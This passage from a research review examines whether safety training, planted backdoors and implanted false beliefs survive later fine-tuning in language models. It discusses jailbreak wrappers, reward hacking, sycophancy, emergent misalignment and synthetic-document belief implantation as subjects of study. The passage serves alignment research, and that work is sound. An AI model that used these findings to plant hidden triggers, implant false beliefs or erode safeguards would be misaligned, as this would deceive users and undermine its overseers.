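Safety data that was less similar to the later training data did better in every comparison except the one with 100 harmful answers and no extra refusals. The linear model explains this well. Later training rewards the language model for complying with requests, and the more those requests resemble the ones it learned to refuse, the more this training weakens its refusals.

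The effect is modest, however. The percentages are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts. If so, and if the answers are independent, the five-point gap on Alpaca has a standard error of about four points, and the ten-point gap with extra refusals has a standard error of about three and a half. Two sets of 5,000 examples drawn from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226. Sets of 1,000 can differ completely, so similarity should matter more for them, but their gaps were mostly smaller. The amount of safety data had a larger effect. After Alpaca training, the model with 1,000 random safety examples gave 56.3% harmful responses, compared with 41.3% for the model with 5,000, although the model with 1,000 had also started out less safe.

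In a second experiment, on the consistency of the later data, Hsiung and colleagues sorted the Alpaca examples into 20 clusters by representation and fine-tuned a chat version of Llama on 100 examples from one cluster, which contained requests for lists. Afterwards, 56.3% of the model's responses were harmful, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to openly harmful data. In the linear model, examples with similar representations push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. But Hsiung and colleagues chose this cluster because earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning on lists is harmful, so the list format may matter more than the examples' similarity to each other.

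None of this measures how consistent the refusals were. If the examples closest to a task also resembled one another, the set closest to the task would have given the model a more consistent refusal that still wore off faster, which would count against the hypothesis.

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, studied how fine-tuning erodes safety training in activation space. They propose that the large early phases of training leave a dominant pattern of behaviour, that later safety training moves the model only a short way from it, and that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to move the model back. They used the model's training history to define the direction of this return and compared it with the change in activations during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, when the direction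 accounted for about 42% (0.65²) of the squared length of the change.

All 24 of their measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and almost any fine-tuning would tend to follow the directions in which they vary most. Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, and the model still learned the new task nearly as well. The similarity ended at −0.21 instead of 0, so blocking may have pushed the model somewhat in the opposite direction, which could explain part of the improvement. Others have used the same idea to prevent misalignment from forming, by blocking a direction during training.

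If later training undoes safety mainly along one direction, overlap explains the damage and a consistent representation gives no protection. A single movement could then weaken refusals on many kinds of request. But one direction evidently does not explain all the damage. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues took the difference in weights between a safe and an unsafe model as their direction, and observed that changes at right angles to it quickly compromise safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded that safety does not occupy a separate set of directions in the weights. They also found that prompts with different safety implications produced overlapping representations in the activations. These results make it doubtful that protecting one direction would be enough in general.

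Safety training does not always wear off. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on models that act as agents and train for safety and helpfulness in either order. The experimenters define the persistence of safety as

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_help and S_safe are the safety scores after helpfulness training alone and after safety training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. It is 0 if the second stage wipes out the gain and 1 if it has no effect. Safety persisted through later helpfulness training, but later safety training almost entirely overrode helpfulness. Overlap alone cannot produce this difference, because g·h equals h·g, so two sets of data overlap equally in either order. The difference must come from something else, such as the margins or the size of the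 errors in each stage.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe false facts implanted in them. One of their methods trains a model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a fact as true, together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They used it to implant 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

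The researchers tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally in a way that resembles true statements. Plausible facts did well on all three tests. Linear probes that distinguish truth from falsehood often classified them much like genuine knowledge. The model gave up absurd facts more readily under questioning, and its representations of them were distinguishable from those of true statements. Facts stated only in a prompt affected the model's answers to related questions, but the model dropped them under pressure.

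Implanted facts that were more similar to genuine knowledge were therefore also more resistant to argument. As with trained characters, resisting a prompt does not show that they would resist further training. There is some reason to expect that they would, because ordinary training on truthful text might strengthen the representation the model uses to treat statements as true, and so also strengthen implanted facts that share it. But plausible facts also contradict less of what the model learned in pretraining, so they might last longer even if their representations played no part.

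The absurd facts would make a good test of consistency. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the belief evidently worked differently in different contexts. If scattered representations fade first, such beliefs should disappear sooner than plausible ones under identical further training. For a fair comparison, experimenters would first need to match the two kinds of belief on how strongly the model expresses them.

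Later work comes close to this test but does not carry it out. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used synthetic documents to give models hidden behaviours, then trained the models to conceal them, and applied probes after each stage. As a side effect, the documents led models to treat unrelated invented companies and fictional characters as real. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes fitted to the original model separated real from unreal entities with an AUROC of 84%. This fell to 65% after training on the documents and recovered to 75% after the concealment training. In a variant, the researchers trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the instruction-trained model. This did less damage, and the AUROC went from 75% to 83%.

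So later training partly reversed an unintended change in what the model represented as real. This result provides little evidence about the beliefs the researchers meant to implant, especially since some of the concealment data repeated the intended behaviour. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether an implanted fact's similarity to genuine knowledge predicts how well it survives further training.

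### Drift and history in small networks

In small networks, a behaviour can last while the representation behind it changes. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on one task after another. When they mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks, a method called replay, a recurrent network learned 18 tasks and kept its accuracy at 95% or above on nearly all of them. Yet its activations on the same inputs gradually changed. After 17 further tasks, the correlation between the old and new activation patterns over a whole trial had dropped to 0.59.

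In image classifiers trained with replay, the representations drifted, but the relations between the representations of different inputs changed much less. A behaviour could therefore stay consistent across inputs while the direction representing it changed. However, replay differs from untargeted training because it keeps training the old behaviour and lets the later layers adjust to the drift. Without replay, the networks mostly forgot the old tasks.

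Si and Qin also tried to hold the old representation in place by adding a penalty for moving it. With replay still running, accuracy on the first task hardly changed, but the network learned new tasks less well. In this setting, therefore, the learned behaviour could persist without a fixed representation.

Language models can also change internally without much visible effect, although the evidence is weaker. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes substantial internal reorganisation in three models during LoRA training, while their refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed near 2 to 3%. But these models hardly refused anything before the training, so their refusal rates could not fall much. A finer measure of their output probabilities did show changes.

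Behaviour can also converge without representations converging. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order. Mutlu compared the networks using CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and reported one minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement.

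In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least 97%. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average, and they classified about 3% of images differently. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, with no sign of shrinking. New linear classifiers trained on the two sets of representations performed almost equally well with 500 labelled images per digit, which means neither network had lost the information needed to classify the digits.

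Earlier training can thus leave traces that don't show up in accuracy. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that language models with nearly equal loss on music retained different amounts of it. Mutlu did not then train the pairs on anything new, so it is unknown whether these traces would affect what the networks forget.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) related a network's training history to its later stability. For each small network, Krishnagopal measured the total distance its representation travelled during training, L, and the straight-line distance from start to finish, D. The ratio L/D, called tortuosity, is 1 for a direct route. A representation that moves three units forward and one unit back has a tortuosity of 2. Tortuosity predicted how much the representation would drift under continued training and under small changes to the weights,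 even after controlling for task complexity, while D predicted neither kind of drift.

This is one of the few results in which an internal measurement taken before further training predicts what happens afterwards. But the measurement predicts drift in the representation, which can occur without a change in behaviour, as it did in Si and Qin's networks.

Krishnagopal's and Mutlu's measures both subtract the average activation before comparing anything, so neither would detect the kind of shift that the consistency hypothesis is about. If fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations for every input, C would be 1, but the subtraction would remove that vector and both measures would show no change. To find out whether consistent shifts survive, researchers need to measure the shifts themselves, at the same layer, before and after the further training.

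### When consistency and margin rise together

Longer training may raise both C and the margin, so even with the right measurements, C could correlate with persistence without affecting it. Suppose that C and the margin each have a correlation of 0.8 with the length of training and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If only the margin affects persistence, and persistence follows it exactly, C will also have a correlation of 0.64 with persistence.

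Statistical adjustment for the margin would reduce this correlation to zero only if the experimenters measured the margin perfectly. If their measurement had a correlation of 0.8 with the true margin, C and persistence would still have a correlation of about 0.45 after adjustment. Krishnagopal's adjustment for task complexity has the same problem if the measure of complexity misses something that affects stability.

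A model that has lost a behaviour will often have less consistent activation shifts as a result, so researchers who measure C only after further training could mistake an effect of the loss for its cause. Measuring C beforehand avoids this problem but does not remove the influence of longer training. To separate the effect of C from that of the margin, experimenters have to change C while holding the margin fixed.

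## Experiments that change consistency on purpose

Experimenters can reduce confounding by setting the consistency of a behaviour themselves instead of measuring whatever training happened to produce. For example, they can randomly choose which copies of a model get an extra training signal that makes their activations more alike. The two groups then cannot differ systematically in data, training length or random seed, so any systematic difference in persistence must come from the extra signal. But the signal may also have raised the margin or damaged the model, so experimenters still have to check for both before attributing the difference to consistency.

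Researchers have intervened on several properties that resemble consistency, but mostly to change how a model behaves right afterwards rather than how long the behaviour lasts.

### Matching outputs and matching activations

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same outputs, or have the same activations, on related inputs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared an output version and an activation version on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Both versions pair a clean prompt, which is a plain question or request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds something that should not change the response, such as a remark that the user likes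 answer A or a role-playing story around a request for drug recipes.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no answers at all. It minimises

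L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(wrapped; θ) − h_{t,l}(clean; θ₀)‖²,

where h_{t,l} is the activation vector at token t after layer l, θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the weights before this training began. The clean activations are a fixed target, so only the wrapped ones move. The average covers every layer but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

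Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped questions and replaced its activations on the prompt with those from the clean version. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised it to only 65%. Training the same model with ACT raised it to 64%, so ACT probably made the activations match only partly, compared with replacing them directly.

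BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model.

The most useful result for the consistency hypothesis is a side measurement on Gemma 3 4B. During BCT, the distance between clean and wrapped activations increased even as the outputs became more alike. Training a model to respond consistently can therefore make its internal representations less consistent, at least by this measure. ACT barely reduced the loss that BCT minimises.

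Gautam, Shah and colleagues, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), found the same division with two more internal methods. One matches the hidden values inside each layer's feed-forward block, and the other matches the pattern of attention between tokens. Training with any one of the three internal methods also lowered the losses of the other two, and all three changed the activations in similar directions. BCT changed them in an unrelated direction in the middle layers and in a partly opposite direction in deeper ones. When an attacker writes the first words of the model's response, the activations on the prompt are the same with and without the attack, so the internal methods have no difference to reduce. BCT stopped these attacks completely.

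An experimenter who wants to raise C should therefore use an internal method, but ACT is not quite the right one. ACT makes the activations for a wrapped request resemble those for the clean version of the same request, whereas C compares the shifts behind a behaviour across different requests. For example, an experimenter might take two harmful requests, each in a clean and a wrapped version, and measure the shift behind refusal from the same neutral state in all four cases. If the clean versions give shifts of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the wrapped versions give (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 1, then C is 0.34 and the model refuses only the clean requests. If ACT worked perfectly, the wrapped shifts would become identical to the clean ones and C would rise to 0.80. It would rise no further because the loss has no term that makes the shifts for different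 requests more alike.

The margin on the wrapped requests would also rise, from −0.5 to 1. If refusals then lasted longer under further training, either the larger margin or the higher C could explain it. Irpan and colleagues did not train their models further, so they did not test whether refusals would last longer.

### When the consistent behaviour is a bad one

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, so it could also make a model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved well. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead applied seven consistency methods to 108 model organisms that already behaved badly, built from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded),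 emergent misalignment, sycophancy about arithmetic, or reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

Two of the methods are BCT and ACT. In the other five, the organism writes its own training answers. For example, one method samples three answers and keeps the one to which the organism gives the highest average probability, and another has the organism revise a first draft. The organism then trains on the resulting answers with LoRA. The table gives changes in the rate of bad behaviour in percentage points.

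| Fault | Runs in which the rate fell | Five answer-writing methods, 7–20B | BCT | ACT | Answer-writing methods, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −22.2 |
| Misleading clue | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | +8.2 |

Consistency training thus generally suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment but amplified sycophancy. The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only 27 organisms per fault and the runs reuse them with different methods. Runs in which the rate stayed the same are also grouped with those in which it rose. Still, the method that keeps the most probable answer reduced sycophancy in only 4 of its 27 runs, so the direction of the sycophancy result is probably right.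 The 70B column covers only two organisms per fault.

The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models' general abilities. After these two methods, the models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Guessing would score 25%. A model that can barely answer questions will also be worse at gaming a test. But the paper's averages by base model are much lower than its averages by method, so it is hard to know how much damage BCT and ACT did.

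Africa and Mani formalise when a behaviour is reinforced. Suppose a method draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. Selection amplifies the misalignment if η rises with s, increasingly so as k grows, and suppresses it if η falls with s. For example, if half of a model's answers are bad and the bad ones always score higher, the highest-scoring of three answers will be bad 87.5% of the time.

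The theorem is correct but explains little of what happened. In most cases η varied by less than ten percentage points across the range of scores, so selection should have had little effect. In a test on reward hacking, drawing one answer and keeping it worked about as well as choosing among several. Training the model on its own most likely answers, without any selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data, because the answers the model writes for itself differ from its usual outputs. Sycophancy is a partial exception because it did not increase without selection or revision, although the comparison was too small to settle which step was responsible.

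Their more intuitive explanation is closer to the consistency hypothesis. They argue that reward hacking is brittle because the model has to find a different trick for each task, while agreeing with the user works everywhere. Pressure towards consistent answers should therefore remove reward hacking and strengthen sycophancy. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8B and a 70B organism to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

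But this compares the outputs of two models, not how similar either model's activations are from one input to another. It is also weak evidence about the cause, because the two faults differ in many other ways. Consistency training increased reward hacking in all ten runs with the 70B organisms, which fits the explanation only if larger models hack more coherently. Africa and Mani suggest this but did not measure it. Sycophancy is also not always amplified. It rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 8B but fell by 0.2 points in Meta's instruction-tuned version.

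Africa and Mani did not train any of their model organisms further after the consistency training. Their experiment therefore shows that a bad behaviour can become more frequent during consistency training, but not that it would resist later training.

### Repetitive safety data

Researchers can also change how uniform a model's representations are by changing how uniform its training data are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, studied safety data, in which the same few refusals recur thousands of times. In one such dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on mixtures with different shares of safety data and measured how often it refused harmless requests, such as how to "smash" an exam. These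 false refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture, and to 97% when it made up all of it. Much of the problem was therefore present before any repetitive refusals were added.

Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to activation variance becoming concentrated along a few directions. Alongside the refusal rates, they report a slightly different property, the rotation of one of the main directions of variation away from where it lay without safety data. That direction's cosine similarity with the original dropped to 0.85 at 40% and 0.75 at 100%.

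They then added a loss meant to prevent false refusals. Their abstract describes it as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the formula has the opposite effect:

L_VCL = −(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²),

where the σ_j² are proportional to the variance along each of the d directions, from largest to smallest. Training lowers the loss, which here means increasing the share of variance in the top k directions. The paper's own explanation of the formula agrees that it encourages concentration. With this loss, the model's score for handling harmless requests correctly on one test rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its general knowledge did not suffer. If the code matches the formula, more concentration went with fewer false refusals, and concentration as such can't be what caused them.

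Concentrated variance also differs from high C. Like Krishnagopal's and Mutlu's measures, it leaves out the average shift, which C depends on. The toy shifts (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0) have all their variance along one direction, but their C is only 0.60. The shifts (2.1, 0), (1.9, 0), (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) split their variance evenly between two directions, yet their C is 0.998. Liu and colleagues measured how often the model refuses straight after training, but did not test whether the refusals, false or justified, survive further training.

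### Removing a shared subspace

Models trained on different harmful datasets tend to shift in a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) used an intervention to test whether misalignment needs something like this direction to form. Nadaf first looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. The main directions of this difference, at most four per layer at three middle layers, formed the persona subspace.

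Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice while deleting this subspace from the activations at every step. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the deletion replaces each activation vector h with

h − QQᵀh,

which sets the component of h inside the subspace to zero and leaves the rest alone. After training, Nadaf stopped deleting anything and tested the model as normal. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

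This is strong evidence that the subspace matters for forming the misalignment, at least in this model. The random control has a weakness, because a random subspace of four directions out of 5,120 holds only about 0.08% of the activations' squared length on average, and the persona subspace holds much more. Deleting another heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the learning, but Nadaf did not test this.

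The intervention also removed the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. Reckless answers about finance itself fell from 90.2% to zero, so the model may have failed to learn from the data. It may instead have learned recklessness that appears only while the subspace is missing, much as a behaviour learned under one system prompt can disappear under another.

It also matters where the directions are deleted. When Nadaf left the activations alone and instead prevented the weight updates from writing along the same directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not exactly comparable. But blocking a direction in the updates evidently does not necessarily stop later activations from using it.

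The subspace mattered less once a model was already misaligned. Deleting it while a trained model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by roughly a third, from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either the model had other routes to the same behaviour, or deletion at that stage is a weaker intervention. If there are other routes, further training that weakened only the shared subspace might leave much of the behaviour in place. The behaviour would then persist mostly because the model had several ways to produce it, rather than because its representation was consistent.

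None of this establishes what keeps a behaviour in place during further training. Nadaf continued the harmful training for a second pass with the deletion still on, and the model stayed almost free of misalignment. That tests whether the deletion keeps preventing misalignment, but not whether a behaviour the model has already learned survives further training. One useful extension would be to train ordinary misaligned models on harmless data, deleting the persona subspace in some and an equally active subspace in others. Another would be to stop the deletion in a protected model and resume the harmful training, to see whether it becomes misaligned any more slowly than a fresh model.

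Even these experiments would test whether a shared representation is present more than how consistent it is. In the toy example, deleting the first number from the shifts (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1) and (2, 0) lowers C from 0.998 to 0, but it also lowers every margin from 1 to −1, so the behaviour is gone before any further training begins.

### A test with matched margins

The missing experiment is the ideal test outlined earlier: the same behaviour and margin, with and without an activation-matching loss, followed by the same further training. What it still lacks is a loss that compares different inputs. The obvious choice is

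L = L_behaviour + λ(1 − C),

where L_behaviour is the ordinary loss for teaching the behaviour and λ sets the strength of the matching. This has a loophole. A model can raise C without making its shifts any less scattered, by adding the same large vector to all of them. Moving the toy shifts (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0) to (8, 2), (8, −2) and (8, 0) raises C from 0.60 to 0.96, but it also raises the margin from 1 to 7. It would be better to penalise the spread itself while holding the average shift at a fixed length.

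| Group | Extra loss while learning the behaviour | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Baseline |
| Matched | Pulls the shifts for different inputs together | Raises C |
| Scattered | Pushes them apart | Lowers C |
| Placebo | Holds activations on unrelated text near their starting values | Constrains training to a similar degree without targeting C |

To match the margins, the experimenter could save many checkpoints from each run and compare them on held-out prompts. The groups may take different numbers of steps to reach the same margin, so the comparison should also include some runs matched on steps. Before going on, the experimenter would confirm that C differs between the groups, including in layers after the one where the loss acts.

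All the extra losses would stop before the further training. The main outcome should be the step at which half of the inputs have lost the behaviour, because that step does not depend on C in the linear model with a steady push. If consistency adds resistance of its own, the matched group should reach this point later. If the delay is as large as the standard deviation between seeds, each group needs about 16 copies for an 80% chance of detecting it.

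A quicker first experiment could reuse the model organisms of Africa and Mani, who have released their code. One fine-tuning run on an 8B model took them about 20 minutes. On average, the answer-writing methods hardly changed how sycophantic their instruction-trained Llama was, so copies from before and after consistency training could be matched at similar rates of sycophancy. A third copy could be trained on its own answers without selection. The next steps would be to measure C and the margin in all three copies, train them on the same ordinary instructions, and see which stops agreeing with wrong answers first.

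## Amount of training as a rival explanation

Overtraining may make a behaviour more persistent and its internal representations more consistent. Extra training raises the margin after the behaviour's measured rate has reached 100%, and it may also make the activation shifts more alike.

The linear model shows how fast the margin should grow. Let the margin m be the log odds of the wanted response, so that probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to margins of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The error on a training example is the probability still missing, which is about e^(−m) once m is large. Updates are proportional to the error, so

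m(t) ≈ ln(e^(m₀) + kt),

where m₀ is the starting margin, t is the learning rate added up over all steps so far, and k depends on the size of the representations and on how much the examples help one another. In the long run, each doubling of t adds only about 0.7 to the margin. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes ten times as long as going from 0.9 to 0.99.

Extra training also evens out the margins. Suppose two inputs whose representations don't overlap start at margins of 2 and 5. By the time the first reaches 6.9, the second is only at about 7.0, because the input with the smaller margin has larger errors and so gets larger updates. Overtraining can therefore produce large, nearly equal margins even when the representations don't overlap. In the earlier worked example, a behaviour with nearly equal margins stayed intact for a long time and then failed all at once.

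Consistency can also raise the margin, because it makes training examples reinforce each other more. If k is nine times as large at C = 0.9 as at C = 0.1, then after the same long training the consistent behaviour's margin is about 2.2 (ln 9) higher, even though both behaviours appear 100% of the time. In an experiment that matched them only on training steps, the consistent one would last longer entirely because of its higher margin.

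Overtraining usually raises C if it adds the same vector to every shift, but not if it only scales up each shift.

### Earlier and later checkpoints

To test the effect of training length, the Llama replicators saved copies of their three 70B organisms after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end of training, then fine-tuned every copy on ordinary questions and answers. Later copies generally kept the backdoor better, although earlier ones already obeyed the trigger perfectly before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that continuing the original training makes the backdoor more resistant to fine-tuning even after the model obeys the trigger every time. The trend appears among copies of the same organism, so differences in model size, optimiser or type of data cannot explain it.

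Counting steps overstates how much the last part of the training adds, because the replicators raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The table shows this effect for the organism trained for 2,940 steps with Adam, assuming the curve ends at zero. The last column applies the logarithmic formula, ignoring the starting margin.

| Step | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Share of the summed learning rate so far | Margin added since the previous checkpoint |
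|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 1% | – |
| 200 | 68% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 400 | 100% | 17% | 1.3 |
| 800 | 91% | 43% | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 51% | 83% | 0.6 |
| 2,940 | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |

Adam rescales its updates as gradients shrink, so the real margin may grow faster than this. But early steps probably still add much more to it than late ones.

In the replicators' later study of 15 backdoors on Llama 8B, training past a certain point did not help the backdoors survive later fine-tuning. Diminishing returns could explain the difference from the 70B results. The 70B checkpoints cover a 29-fold range of training steps, whereas doubling an already long run adds about 0.7 to the margin. Under the steady push of the worked example, the backdoor would then survive seven more steps, a gain that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

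The later training also differed. The 70B test used ordinary answers, while the 15 backdoors were mostly tested with pirate training, which starts with larger errors. If the total push from ordinary answers is 4, a behaviour with a margin of 3.5 is lost and one with a margin of 4.5 survives indefinitely. If pirate training pushes much harder, the same extra margin only delays the loss. Model size could also explain the different results. Giving the 70B checkpoints pirate training, and 8B checkpoints ordinary training, would help separate these explanations.

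Neither study measured C at successive checkpoints, so the 70B result is also compatible with the consistency hypothesis. If C stopped rising by step 400 while persistence kept improving, the margin would be the better explanation.

### Uniform shifts from narrow data

There is good evidence that narrow training can create a uniform shift in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as documents stating false facts or bad medical advice. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts, recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position. Adding these average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made that model write text resembling its fine-tuning data,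 even in response to unrelated prompts.

They then gave the differences to another language model, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified the general subject for 91% of 33 model organisms after asking the models five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences.

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the shift with the original model's. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made a Qwen and a Llama model better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply, but not a Gemma model.

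Fine-tuning on fewer examples produced both a weaker shift and weaker belief in the false facts. This is the confounding that the rival explanation describes, in which more training strengthens both the behaviour and a shared shift. However, adding unrelated text while keeping all 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the shift, even though it increased the total amount of training. One unrelated text for every ten documents was enough to weaken it greatly. This also weakened the false beliefs considerably in the Llama model, but much less in the other two. Ordinary chat training, which is much broader, left little or no readable trace. The narrowness of the data therefore matters at least as much as the amount.

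These results do not show that C was high, because an average can be easy to interpret even when the individual shifts vary widely around it. They also come from comparing two versions of a model on unrelated text, rather than comparing prompts with the behaviour on and off.

Minder and colleagues did not train the organisms further to see whether the shifts would last, but their ablation gives some reason to expect that they would not. If removing a shift improves predictions of ordinary text, then training on ordinary text should tend to weaken the shift. Because the shift is present on every input, every kind of later training can act on it. The planted behaviour might still survive, since the mixing experiments show that a model can keep much of a false belief while losing most of the uniform shift.

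### Readable and natural organisms

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in other data was a less reliable way to make a behaviour harder to detect when they kept the behaviour's strength fixed. They used seven training methods to make small models believe false baking facts, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the methods produced it at similar rates. They then looked for the behaviour using a model trained to interpret activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

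The disagreement may arise because Minder and colleagues held the number of fine-tuning documents constant, so mixing in other data could weaken the behaviour as well as the trace. But if the rate of the behaviour is matched instead, the methods differ in how much training they received.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new "student" models on answers written by their organisms, using a different base model for each student. The interpreting model identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms. The researchers suggest that the students learned from more natural text and so did not learn the stylistic peculiarities of the original training data. Adding the behaviour during a model's normal preference training, instead of afterwards, also tended to make it hard for the interpreting model to identify.

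Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many public model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some organisms trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 mentioned it or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 unrelated completions. In a sample of those mentions, 41% had no connection to the prompt. Commenters called some of the other evidence weak, because one would expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well.

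Such damage could make overtraining counterproductive. If long training on narrow data makes a model worse at ordinary text, later training on ordinary text starts with larger errors and makes larger updates. The extra training would then raise the backdoor's margin but also increase the updates that wear it down. This might be another reason longer training did not help the 15 backdoors survive, though the replicators' planting data included normal answers, which should have limited the damage.

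Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared ways of training models to have biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. Among models that showed the bias often enough, those trained by direct preference optimisation kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Even among models trained without added chat data, nearly all lacked the kind of readable trace that Minder and colleagues had found, so narrow fine-tuning does not always produce one.

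Adding chat data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. One chat dataset introduced a uniform habit of using bullet points, which appeared in 11.1% of the organisms' reasoning, compared with 1.5% originally.

None of these studies tested whether readable or natural organisms keep their behaviours longer. For now, readability is evidence about how training shapes a model's internals, but only indirect evidence about whether behaviours persist.

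### When longer training makes abilities fragile

More training can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied alignment collapse, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about as well as one with half as much pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

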